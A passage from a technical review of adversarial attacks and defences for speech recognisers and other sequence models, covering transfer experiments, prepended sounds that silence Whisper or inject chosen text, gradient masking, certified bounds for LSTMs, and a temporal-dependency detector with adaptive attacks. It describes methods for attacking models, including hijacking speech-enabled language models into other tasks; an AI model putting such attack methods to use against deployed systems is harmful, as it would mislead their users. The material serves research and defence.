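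Training choices can matter as much as the type of layer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) compared DeepSpeech 2, which has recurrent layers and a CTC loss, with a Transformer encoder-decoder. A strong targeted attack defeated both models, whose outputs differed from the attacker's sentences by only 5.1% and 4.0% of words respectively. With PGD limited to seven steps and a maximum change of 0.01, the word error rate was 97.5% for DeepSpeech 2 and 22.6% for the Transformer.

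They then retrained the Transformer without label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model on slightly less certain labels. Its error rate under the same PGD attack rose to 58.6%, closing almost half the gap to DeepSpeech 2. Under FGSM with the same limit, the rate instead fell from 65.3% to 22.2%. Because one training setting can change the results this much in either direction, a difference between two complete recognisers is very weak evidence about the effect of recurrence.

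### Recurrence and transfer

Recurrence could also protect a recogniser by making adversarial examples created on another model less likely to work on it. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tested this in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) by changing one part of a small recogniser at a time. The recogniser identified the spoken digits one to nine in one-second clips. It had about 250,000 weights and used a simple recurrent layer instead of an LSTM.

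For each version, they trained five copies with identical settings. They altered recordings until one copy gave a chosen wrong digit with more than 99% confidence, then tried the recordings on the other four. An example transferred if the second copy gave the same wrong digit:

| Change to the recogniser | Transfer | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | – |
| Images of digits as input instead of speech | 19% | −23 |
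| Trainable layers instead of cepstral coefficients | 60% | +18 |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% | +46 |
| One label per clip instead of one per frame | 99% | +57 |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% | −23 |
| Four digits per clip instead of one | 4% | −38 |

Replacing the recurrent layer more than doubled the transfer rate and barely changed accuracy (94% instead of 95%). This is the best direct evidence in these studies that recurrence hinders an attacker, because the experiment changed only that layer and the effect was large.

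However, switching to one label per clip had a larger effect. Nearly every example then transferred, even though that version kept its recurrent layer. This fits Gong and Poellabauer's result, in which examples transferred from a convolutional network to an LSTM that also gave one label per clip.

Attacks may transfer less often on longer sequences simply because every item has to transfer. If each digit transfers independently with a probability of 42%, the probability that all four transfer is $0.42^4$, or about 3%, close to the measured 4%. A 15-word sentence would be much harder still, whatever network processes it.

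Abdullah and colleagues removed the usual limit on perturbation size so that the attack would suit every version, and they don't report how large the changes were. If the attack made larger changes for the convolutional version, those examples might have transferred better for that reason alone.

The effect also disappeared in full-size recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues trained several large models without recurrent layers on LibriSpeech, and no targeted examples transferred between them. They argue that large vocabularies, long sentences and complex models already push the transfer rate to zero, which would hide any effect of recurrence. That is plausible, but it also means recurrence isn't needed to explain why targeted examples fail to transfer between real recognisers. They also expect LSTMs to lower the rate more than a simple recurrent layer does, but this remains untested.

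In some newer recognisers, targeted examples do transfer. Self-supervised models such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT first learn from large amounts of untranscribed speech, usually by predicting hidden parts of it, and then learn to transcribe. Olivier and Raj made targeted examples on each of two Wav2Vec2 models that had started from the same pretrained encoder, and tested them on the other. The resulting transcripts differed from the attacker's sentence by 48% of words in one direction and 61% in the other. Between their LSTM and Transformer models, the difference was at least 96%.

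Untargeted examples also transferred to some extent between the two types of network. Perturbations made on the LSTM CTC model raised the Transformer LAS model's word error rate from about 4% to 34%. Those made on the Transformer CTC model raised the LSTM LAS model's rate from 5% to 14%. Neekhara and colleagues found that the universal sound made for DeepSpeech also ruined 42.05% of transcripts from a convolutional recogniser based on WaveNet. None of these comparisons tested the second model with random noise, so ordinary sensitivity to noise may explain some of the damage.

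Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) followed up the targeted result in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They made 85 examples using a Wav2Vec2 model and a HuBERT model together, then tried them on other recognisers. They measured success as one minus the word error rate relative to the attacker's sentence. The score reached 80.9% for a larger HuBERT model. Among models without self-supervised pretraining, it was 5.9% for one with recurrent layers and 6.5% for a Transformer, so recurrence made no visible difference.

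Olivier and colleagues also trained Wav2Vec2 models from scratch, with the same architecture. Adversarial examples made on pretrained models partly succeeded against other pretrained models but failed against those trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore changed the transfer rate even though the architecture, which has no recurrent layers, stayed the same. The researchers suggest that self-supervised models learn more of the same features and so share more weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

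The difficulty of the target also mattered here. When Olivier and colleagues tried only to put the word "But" at the start of a transcript, an average of 18% of examples transferred between five small Conformers. In earlier work on DeepSpeech 2, the comparable rate for whole sentences was zero.

Attacks can fail to transfer even between designs without recurrent layers. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's Transformer recogniser, on perturbations made for Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. Whisper's word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. The study attributes this to the difference between CTC and encoder-decoder models, but also notes that Whisper processes audio differently and uses different tokens. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that examples made on Whisper did transfer to CTC versions of Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. Its attack altered features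 of the speech and then resynthesised the audio, so the kind of perturbation may matter as much as the difference between the designs.

### Silencing a recogniser without recurrent layers

Whisper is a simple test of whether prepended attacks need recurrence. Like LAS, it has an encoder, attention and a decoder that reads its own earlier tokens, but it has no recurrent layers. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a sound that would make Whisper output its end marker immediately. The sound was 0.64 seconds long, with an amplitude limited to 2% of full scale.

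The attack used a separate sound for each of eight versions of Whisper. These sounds silenced the model on 97.8% to 99.7% of unseen LibriSpeech recordings, while a random sound had no effect. The success rate was about the same as on the LAS model with an LSTM decoder, though the sounds for Whisper were much shorter. The attack can therefore silence a model without an LSTM on almost every recording, but the comparison can't show whether an LSTM makes the attack slightly easier or harder, because the models also differ in size and training data.

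Most of the failures were on long recordings. For the smallest multilingual model, recordings where the attack failed had normal transcripts of about 75 words on average, compared with 18 for the rest. The attack still cut those transcripts to an average of 11 words, almost entirely by deletion.

Raina and colleagues also used gradients to measure how strongly the first output depended on each part of the audio. The gradient for the prepended sound was about 170 times as large as the gradient for the speech when the attack on that model succeeded, but only about half as large when it failed. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation for LAS, that the decoder relies on the attacker's sound and makes little use of the speech.

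The sounds were less universal than the main result suggests. They still worked on more than 90% of recordings from three other collections, but often failed when Whisper had to translate speech into English. In that task, the success rate against the medium-sized model fell to 10.5% on French. A sound made for one version of Whisper was also unlikely to silence another unless the attacker had optimised it for both.

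Output feedback can't explain this attack, because the end marker is the first thing the decoder writes and there are no earlier words to feed back. What LAS and Whisper have in common is that the decoder can end the transcript before using the whole recording. RNN-T and CTC models have to process every frame:

| Model | Recurrent part | Earlier tokens fed back | Can stop before using all the audio | Silenced by a prepended sound |
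|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS (Lu and colleagues) | LSTM decoder | Yes | Yes | 99.5% |
| Whisper (Raina and colleagues) | None | Yes | Yes | 97.8–99.7% |
| RNN-T (Lu and colleagues) | LSTM prediction network | Yes | No | 41.2% |
| CTC (Lu and colleagues) | None | No | No | 1.3% |

Early stopping explains most of the pattern, and recurrence explains little of it. Output feedback could explain the remaining gap between RNN-T and CTC. But with only one model of each type to compare, the gap could also come from the joint network or from the encoders having been trained separately.

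In a later paper, *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues attacked language models that accept speech by prepending sounds to the input. The sounds could make a model produce no output or perform a different task from the one requested.

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) tested 13 recognisers by adding a sound of about one second to the start of recordings. Five used CTC, and eight had decoders that read their own earlier tokens. None of the 13 had recurrent layers, and none was an RNN-T. In one experiment, the sound was meant to add "Give me a wrong answer" to the start of the transcript without changing the rest. This worked on 94% to almost 100% of recordings for the CTC models and on 92% to 100% for the others.

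A CTC model can be very vulnerable to a prepended sound when the attacker only wants to add text. The model outputs a few words for the frames containing the sound, then transcribes the speech. In the rest of the transcript, 1% to 4% of words changed for the CTC models, compared with 10% to 21% for the six versions of Whisper. The figure was 2% for the two other encoder-decoder models, so feedback from earlier tokens does not necessarily disturb the later text.

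In a second experiment, the sound had to replace the whole transcript with an invented command. The success rate was 84% to almost 100% on the eight models with output feedback. Liu and colleagues report no such results for CTC. They argue that a CTC decoder confines the effect of a short sound to nearby frames, whereas a decoder with feedback can carry that effect forward and then end the transcript early. Their results fit this argument but don't show how much of the effect comes from feedback and how much from early stopping.

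Much of the apparent weakness of recurrence in LAS and RNN-T may therefore come from other features of their decoders. This conclusion applies only to recurrence over the output text, because the encoders of every model in the table and all 13 in *GhostPrefix* process the audio without recurrent layers. A recurrent encoder, which carries a state from frame to frame, could still give a prepended sound a lasting effect on the speech that follows, but none of these universal attacks with a chosen transcript tested one.

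### Exchanging only the recurrent component

A decisive experiment would start with a CTC recogniser whose encoder runs only forwards, like Mozilla's DeepSpeech. Such a model doesn't feed its output back in and can't stop early. Apart from a few frames of context at the boundary, a prepended sound can affect the later character probabilities only through the LSTM's state. A second version would replace the LSTM with self-attention, also limited to earlier frames and the same short look-ahead. Both versions would need the same audio processing, training data, loss and label smoothing, and similar accuracy on ordinary speech.

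Both versions would turn their outputs into text in the same way, without a language model. The attacks would have the same limits on length, loudness and computation, with silence and random noise as baselines. Each version would need several training runs, because even identically trained copies can respond differently to the same example. If the LSTM version lost the speech after the prepended sound much more often than the other version, consistently across training runs and several attacks, recurrence over the audio would be the weak point.

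To test recurrence over the text, researchers would run the same comparison on an RNN-T with a fixed encoder and three prediction networks: an LSTM, a Transformer and a simple network that reads only the last token. They would retrain the joint network for each and include target transcripts of several words, because an empty transcript never changes the LSTM's state. If all three were equally vulnerable, the cause would lie in the encoder or in output feedback. If the LSTM were more vulnerable than both alternatives, that would be the first direct support for the hypothesis of bad recurrent states.

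## Are recurrent models robust, or only hard to measure?

When an attack fails on a recurrent model, the model may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak to find an error that exists. Houdini's targeted attack mostly failed on an LSTM recogniser in 2017, but a year later Carlini and Wagner made another one output every sentence they chose. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The paper examined nine defences for image classifiers whose designers had claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

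### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a model's input gradients are of little use to an attacker even though the model is not robust. One cause that Athalye and colleagues describe is a vanishing or exploding gradient, which arises when a model feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. They were describing defences that run a network repeatedly to clean up an image before classifying it, but recurrent networks are built the same way. For example, the gradient of the single neuron resting at −0.71 almost vanishes over 50 steps, yet a small, constant change to the input flips the neuron's sign.

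Athalye and colleagues attacked the image defences without differentiating through the clean-up loop, by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. This approach doesn't work on a recurrent classifier, because its loop does the classifying. An attacker would have to try another method, such as Deka and colleagues' method of differentiating one state update at a time.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

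1. A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative attack.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

In each case the attack must be performing badly, because an attacker with more steps, information or freedom can do anything a more restricted attacker can.

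The first sign appears in a study of recurrent models, Galib and Bashyal's *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2023), where FGSM did more damage than an iterative attack to all seven classifiers. One of them was purely convolutional, so recurrence can't be the whole explanation. The sign also appears in Żelasko and colleagues' results for a Transformer, but only when they trained it with label smoothing. Label smoothing can apparently mask gradients even in a model with no recurrent layers.

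The evidence on black-box attacks is incomplete, because Gong and Poellabauer report no direct attack on their LSTM to compare with the transferred examples.

Several attacks on recurrent models, including Carlini and Wagner's, reach a 100% success rate. The clearest exception is the targeted attack on Olivier and Raj's LSTM recogniser with attention, which succeeded 66% of the time. Their LSTMs did worse than their Transformers under an untargeted attack, so the 66% seems to reflect the difficulty of forcing a chosen transcript more than robustness.

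For the random search, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points within the limit. None of the studies of recurrent models described so far reports such a search. Results on the fifth sign are mixed. Raising the limit steadily helped the attack on Deka and colleagues' digit classifier, but it made little difference to the attack on Gong and Poellabauer's LSTM below a certain threshold.

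Passing all five tests would not prove that a model's gradients are useful. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still came to treat the list as sufficient, particularly for defences that add random noise to a network.

### How a certified bound works

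A certified bound covers every change up to a stated size, including changes that nobody has tried. Take a recurrent network with one unit, $s_t = \tanh(u x_t + w s_{t-1})$, and let the attacker change each input by up to $e$. The output of tanh never changes by more than its argument does. The altered state therefore stays within a distance $r_t$ of the original state, where

$$r_t = |w|\,r_{t-1} + |u|\,e, \qquad r_0 = 0.$$

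With $u = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, the outcome depends on whether $w$ is above or below 1:

| Step | Bound for $w = 0.9$ | Bound for $w = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 0.097 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |

The bound never reaches 0.1 for $w = 0.9$, but for $w = 1.1$ it passes 2 at step 32. Two states between −1 and 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so the bound is uninformative from that step on.

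The neuron with $w = 1.1$ may still be quite robust. Without input, its state can rest at about 0.50. Because tanh is an increasing function, the attacker's best strategy is to push in the same direction at every step. Pushes of 0.01 move the state only to about 0.45 or 0.54, so the true radius is about 0.05. The bound is so much larger because it assumes that tanh has its steepest slope, 1, at every step, whereas the slope near 0.50 is about 0.75.

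A verifier, the program that computes such bounds, can tighten them by tracking the range of each state and using only the slopes that occur in that range. Ranges alone lose information when a network has many units. For example, if two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.45 and 0.54, their difference is 0, but their separate ranges would allow a difference of up to 0.09 in either direction. Most verifiers therefore also record how units depend on the input or on each other.

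Finally, the verifier compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class still scores higher, no permitted change can alter the answer. Otherwise, the result is "unknown", because the model may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

### Why LSTMs are harder to certify

Verifiers usually enclose each nonlinear function between linear ones, which are easy to carry through the next matrix multiplication. For a simple recurrent network, two straight lines around the tanh curve are enough. An LSTM also multiplies gates by contents, so the result depends on two variables at once and forms a curved surface. The verifier has to enclose this surface between two planes:

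$$A_l x + B_l y + C_l \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; A_u x + B_u y + C_u$$

Suppose $x$ and $y$ each range from −1 to 1, and two planes bound the product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ from above and below. The product is 0.557 at the corner (1, 1) and −0.205 at the opposite corner, (−1, −1). A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so the upper plane must be at least 0.176 high at the centre. The other two corners force the lower plane down to −0.176 or less. Any two such planes are therefore at least 0.35 apart at the centre, where the product is exactly 0.

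If $x$ and $y$ lie between −0.1 and 0.1 instead, the minimum gap is only 0.005. The gap grows roughly with the square of the ranges. Slack therefore accumulates over time, because a gap at one step widens the ranges at the next. Each LSTM unit adds three such products per step, one for each gate.

### Verifiers from 2019 to 2026

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) presented robustness guarantees for simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, with applications in vision, text and speech. Its verifier finds the bounding planes by gradient-based optimisation. This is slow, and according to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), it isn't guaranteed to find the best plane.

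*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) derives formulas for the planes case by case instead of searching for them. It represents the possible states as a zonotope, which is a centre plus error terms that units can share. Units with the same error terms move together, so the verifier doesn't treat their errors as independent. On one simple recurrent network for digit images, the certified sizes were on average 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's. On one LSTM, the average running time fell from 46.78 to 2.66 minutes.

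Ryou and colleagues' verifier, Prover, samples points on the surface and uses linear programming to find a plane close to them. It then calculates exactly how far the plane cuts through the surface and shifts the plane by that amount so that the bound holds everywhere. The tightest plane for one product isn't always the best for the whole proof, so Prover computes five candidate planes for each side of each product's surface. It then uses gradient descent to find the mixture that gives the correct class the largest proven lead.

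One test compared Prover with POPQORN on an LSTM with 32 units that read digit images as seven strips. It used only ten images because POPQORN was slow. For changes to the first strip, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, Prover took 348, and a version of Prover without the mixing step took 65. Both versions of Prover certified larger changes than POPQORN. All three methods certified smaller changes for early strips than for late ones, because looseness in the bounds from an early strip passes through more updates. This pattern reflects how the bounds work and does not show that attackers should target the first strip.

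| Verifier | How it encloses the products | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | Gradient-based search for planes | Images, text, speech |
| Cert-RNN | Formulas for each case, with zonotopes | Digit images, sentiment, toxic comments, malicious web addresses |
| Prover | Linear programming, then a learned mixture of planes | Digit images, spoken words, motion sensors |

Sequence length was the main obstacle for Prover. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.01, Prover certified 91% of correctly classified images if the network read them in four strips, but only 63% if it read them in seven. Network size mattered much less. With four strips, Prover certified 95% for both an LSTM with 128 units and one with three layers.

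Ryou and colleagues also certified speech classifiers, which requires bounds on the audio processing as well as on the LSTM. One classifier recognised spoken digits in recordings of about 15 frames. For changes at −80 dB relative to the recording's peak, the version of Prover without mixing certified 70% of the recordings, but only 20% when the researchers replaced their bounds on the audio processing with simple ranges. For a classifier that distinguished 35 spoken words, the full version of Prover certified 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

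At −100 dB, the permitted change is at most a hundred-thousandth of the peak. A 16-bit recording stores whole numbers up to 32,767, so this is at most a third of the smallest step it can represent. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged −31 dB, a peak almost 3,000 times as high. Their attack had to make a full recogniser output a chosen sentence, whereas the proof rules out any error by a word classifier, so the two figures aren't limits on the same quantity. Still, the proof covers almost none of the range of changes an attacker would consider.

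Recent work has tightened the bounds, but long sequences are still difficult. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from POPQORN's bounds and splits the range of an influential unit when a proof fails. If a unit's input lies between −0.04 and 0.09, for example, the verifier treats the cases below and above 0 separately, which allows tighter bounding lines in each, and the proof must succeed in both. Each split doubles the number of cases, so the verifier estimates which units contribute most to the output and splits only a few of them.

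They raised the permitted change in steps of 0.001 until the original bound failed, then checked whether splitting could make the proof succeed. For tanh networks with 64 units that read small colour images, splitting proved 30 of 50 failed cases with eight time steps and 4 of 50 with 32 time steps. For LSTMs with 32 units, it proved 23 of 34 with two time steps and 8 of 50 with seven. The longest LSTM sequence they tested had seven time steps, while DeepSpeech takes 150 for three seconds of speech.

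A low certified robustness figure can also reflect how a network was trained. Du and colleagues found that training on FGSM or PGD examples increased provable robustness only slightly, while training designed to tighten the verifier's ranges helped much more. The attack-trained networks may have become more robust in ways the verifier could not prove.

### Seven time-series models under attack

Galib and Bashyal compared recurrent and convolutional models directly. One of their tasks was to tell from brain signals whether a person's eyes were open or closed. They used FGSM and two iterative attacks, the basic iterative method (BIM), which starts at the original input, and PGD, which starts at a random point nearby. The table gives accuracy in percent:

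| Model | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82 | 59 | 72 | 62 |
| LSTM with several layers | 82 | 62 | 74 | 67 |
| GRU | 81 | 59 | 74 | 61 |
| Simple recurrent network | 75 | 65 | 73 | 66 |
| Convolutional network | 77 | 66 | 74 | 65 |
| Convolutional layers, then LSTM | 76 | 54 | 69 | 59 |
| ConvLSTM | 79 | 61 | 75 | 56 |

They conclude that the GRU and the simple recurrent network seem more vulnerable than the others. But on this task, the simple recurrent network lost the fewest percentage points under its most damaging attack. Its 65% accuracy matched the convolutional network's, so the table shows no clear effect of recurrence. They also tested five forecasting tasks, where the models' errors under attack were often close. For power consumption, FGSM raised the typical error to between 0.22 and 0.28, and the convolutional network's was 0.24.

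The iterative attacks were probably badly configured. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM did little damage because it starts at the original input, but so does FGSM. They used limits of 0.1 to 0.3 and step sizes of 0.1 to 0.2, so the attack could reach the edge of the permitted range in one to three steps. If the step size equals the limit, the first round of BIM is identical to FGSM, so an attacker could do as much damage as FGSM by stopping there.

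They also tuned the limits and steps separately for each attack and model, so the attacks weren't equally strong. The models' accuracy without an attack ranged from 75% to 82%, and the paper doesn't give their sizes. A fair comparison would need attack strength, accuracy without an attack and model size to match, and none of them clearly does.

### State space models and adversarial training

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, controlled the attacks better. They compared S4; DSS and S5, two simplified relatives of S4; Mamba; and Mega, which combines a simple linear recurrence with attention. The models classified images pixel by pixel, in sequences of 784 steps for handwritten digits and 1,024 for small colour photographs.

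Some models received adversarial training, in which each training step uses altered inputs instead of the originals:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum represents the worst permitted perturbation, which PGD approximates in ten steps. The outer minimum adjusts the weights $\theta$. A variant called TRADES also trains on the original inputs and penalises differences between the model's outputs for an original and its perturbed version.

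Qi and colleagues tested every model with ten steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of three gradient attacks and a random search. On the digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the two tests gave very different pictures. The table shows accuracy under attack in percent:

| Model | Ordinary training: PGD | AutoAttack | TRADES: PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
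| S4 | 4.57 | 0.07 | 99.11 | 89.01 |
| DSS | 7.34 | 0.23 | 98.97 | 89.46 |
| S5 | 3.66 | 0.29 | 98.17 | 81.15 |
| Mega | 9.54 | 0.25 | 99.05 | 11.09 |
| Mamba | 25.53 | 0.09 | 98.86 | 53.03 |

After ordinary training, Mamba looked the most robust under PGD, and Qi and colleagues suggest that its input-dependent update may help. That advantage disappeared under AutoAttack. After adversarial training with TRADES, all five models looked almost perfectly robust under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced Mega's accuracy to about chance and left DSS at 89.46%.

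After training directly on PGD examples, S4 correctly classified 99.92% of digits altered by PGD, but only 53.26% of unaltered digits. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.26%. Qi and colleagues think the models fitted this particular attack instead of learning the digits. PGD uses the correct label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation may have contained information about the label.

This is strong evidence that PGD overstated robustness, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that recurrence was responsible. The models averaged their outputs over all pixels before classifying, which gives the gradient a short path to each pixel. Qi and colleagues also did not run the same test on a non-recurrent network.

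On the photographs, PGD training worked more normally. The attacker's limit was 0.031, and the table again gives accuracy in percent:

| Model after PGD training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 64.67 | 36.19 | 30.90 |
| DSS | 64.92 | 37.31 | 31.65 |
| S5 | 53.93 | 31.49 | 28.89 |
| Mega | 72.54 | 40.53 | 25.79 |
| Mamba | 58.69 | 35.98 | 33.07 |

With PGD training, Mega was the most accurate model under PGD attack, but under the stronger AutoAttack it was the least accurate and Mamba was the most accurate. Qi and colleagues conclude that attention improves the results of adversarial training and that input-dependent updates do not. These AutoAttack results contradict both conclusions, although with TRADES training Mega was the most accurate under AutoAttack, at 37.50%.

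They also report that Mega overfitted during PGD training, citing a fall in its accuracy under PGD from a best of 40.53% to 30.68% at the end. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 25.79% to 25.26%, so most of the accuracy it lost under PGD may never have reflected real robustness.

Qi and colleagues propose a fix, a small module that rescales the state space layer's output, and its results show a similar reversal. One version of the module raised the accuracy of PGD-trained DSS from 37.31% to 40.68% under PGD but lowered it from 31.65% to 28.48% under AutoAttack. In the other combinations they tried on the photographs, the module helped under both attacks.

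Their theoretical explanation has problems too. They argue that models with fixed coefficients can't reduce the effect of a perturbation below a certain minimum. But this minimum is proportional to the square of the perturbation's mean, so it is zero for perturbations that average to zero. For Mamba, they argue that the effect can grow without limit as the step size $\Delta_t$ approaches 0, because the weight on the input contains a division by $\Delta_t A$. For one component of the state, this weight is

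$$\bar B_t = \frac{e^{\Delta_t A} - 1}{\Delta_t A}\,\Delta_t B.$$

The numerator of the fraction shrinks as fast as the denominator, so the fraction approaches 1 and the whole weight approaches 0. With $A = -1$ and $\Delta_t = 0.01$, the weight is about $0.00995\,B$. Qi and colleagues did measure, after TRADES training, a more than 40-fold increase in the difference between altered and unaltered inputs across Mamba's state space layers, but small step sizes can't explain that increase through this weight.

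The comparison used the same limits, attacks, width and number of layers for all five models. The layers differed, however: S5 had no additional linear layer, while Mega had two as well as attention. Accuracy without an attack also ranged from 53.93% to 72.54% after PGD training, so a model could score higher under attack only because it classified more photographs correctly to begin with. The study did not include an LSTM.

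### Combining attacks and proofs

Attacks and proofs approach a model's true robustness from opposite sides. For a given limit $\varepsilon$, let $R$ be the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Let $V$ be the share that a verifier certifies, and $A$ the share that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks researchers have tried. Then

$$V(\varepsilon) \le R(\varepsilon) \le A(\varepsilon).$$

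Ryou and colleagues report only a lower limit on the robustness of their digit classifiers. Among correctly classified images, the true share that is robust is between 91% and 100% for the LSTM with four strips and between 63% and 100% for the one with seven. The longer sequence may have made the model less robust, or it may only have made robustness harder to prove. If a strong attack on the seven-strip model succeeded on 5% of these images, its range would shrink to 63–95%, and better attacks and tighter proofs would have to close the remaining gap of 32 percentage points.

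To settle whether recurrence matters, researchers would need both numbers for the same trained models, including LSTMs, state space models, Transformers and convolutional networks with similar sizes, training and ordinary accuracy. The attacks should start from several points, run until more steps no longer help, and include a search without gradients. Researchers should also vary the sequence length and compare models that decide from the last state with models that average all their states, because vanishing gradients should affect the two differently.

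For now, this is practical only for small models and short sequences. For an LSTM on inputs as long as a spoken sentence, the certified share would probably be close to zero, and researchers would have to rely on attacks or on randomised smoothing, which derives a statistical guarantee from a model's outputs on many noisy copies of an input. Short sequences could already give a clear result. If one model's certified share is higher than another model's accuracy under attack, the first model is more robust at that limit, and no later attack or proof can change that.

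## Can defenders make use of the order of the input?

Certified bounds cover only short sequences and very small changes, so defenders of full speech recognisers have to rely on defences that researchers can test but not prove. Some of these defences use the order of the input. A recogniser should transcribe the beginning of an unaltered sentence in much the same way whether or not it also receives the end. If an attacker has added a perturbation tuned to the whole recording, the transcript of the beginning may change when the end is removed.

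### The temporal dependency test

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, built a detector on this idea. The detector transcribes the whole clip and then the first part alone, usually the first half. It cuts the full transcript to the length of the partial one and measures how much the two differ. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the clip.

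Suppose someone says "close the window before it rains" and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. Cutting the clip in half splits the word "window", so the first half alone is transcribed as "close the winds". One of these three words differs from "close the window", the start of the full transcript, so the error rate is 33%. An attacker now alters the clip so that the full transcript reads "open the front door". The first half of the altered clip is transcribed as "old when a". All three words differ from "open the front", so the error rate is 100%. A threshold of 50% would separate the two clips.

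Yang and colleagues tried the detector on examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random altered clip looks less consistent than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The last column shows a small LSTM that they trained to recognise altered clips directly:

| Recordings | Word errors | Character errors | Length of matching start | Trained LSTM |
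|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.859 | 0.712 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.645 |

The position of the cut made little difference. The best result on LibriSpeech was 0.969, with the cut four-fifths of the way through the clip and character errors as the measure.

These scores are good but leave many false alarms. If the detector's values for altered and ordinary clips were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 could catch 85% of altered clips but would also flag 15% of ordinary ones. The detector also flagged every adversarial song from a different attack, which targeted the Kaldi recogniser, but Yang and colleagues give no false alarm rate for ordinary songs. They did not test it on one-second spoken commands, which are too short to have a useful first half.

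### Why cutting the clip changes the transcript

The test can work only if later audio affects the transcript of earlier audio. In a CTC recogniser that reads only forwards, cutting off the second half leaves nearly all the character probabilities in the first half unchanged. If the recogniser takes the most probable symbol at each frame, the two transcripts agree except near the cut, so every altered clip passes the test.

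Yang and colleagues used a bidirectional version of DeepSpeech with a beam search, so later audio could influence early characters through both the network and the search. The test therefore detects early text that depends on later audio, rather than damage to a state carried forwards.

Altered clips may also fail because they are fragile. Faint random noise destroyed Carlini and Wagner's target transcripts, and cutting a clip disturbs it too. Ordinary speech survives the cut because the sounds in the first half are usually enough to identify the words.

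### Attackers who know about the test

Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if someone builds it after the defence is fully specified and uses that knowledge. Yang and colleagues tried three such attacks. The first altered only the first half of the clip, in the hope that the rest would add nothing to the transcript, and succeeded on 2% of recordings. The second altered the halves separately and then joined them, but it also failed. In one example, the separate halves produced "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined clip produced "this is a quantity of people" and more of the original sentence.

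The third attack was much stronger. It optimised one perturbation for the whole clip and for the first part at the same time:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x+\delta,\,t) + \ell((x+\delta)_k,\,t_k)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the target text, and $(x+\delta)_k$ and $t_k$ are the first parts of the altered clip and of the target. When attacker and defender used the same cut, the detector's AUC fell to 0.607 with word errors and 0.518 with character errors, close to guessing. Yang and colleagues responded by letting the defender choose the cut at random, between 20% and 80% of the clip. The table gives the AUC with word errors for an attacker who prepared for one or more cuts:

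| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Defender cuts at 1/2 | Defender cuts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that attackers do worse as they prepare for more cuts and that the random version is robust. The first conclusion fits the middle column, but in the right-hand column, where the defender cuts at random, attackers did better with each additional cut they prepared for. They also prepared only for cuts in the second half of the clip, although the defender's could come much earlier.

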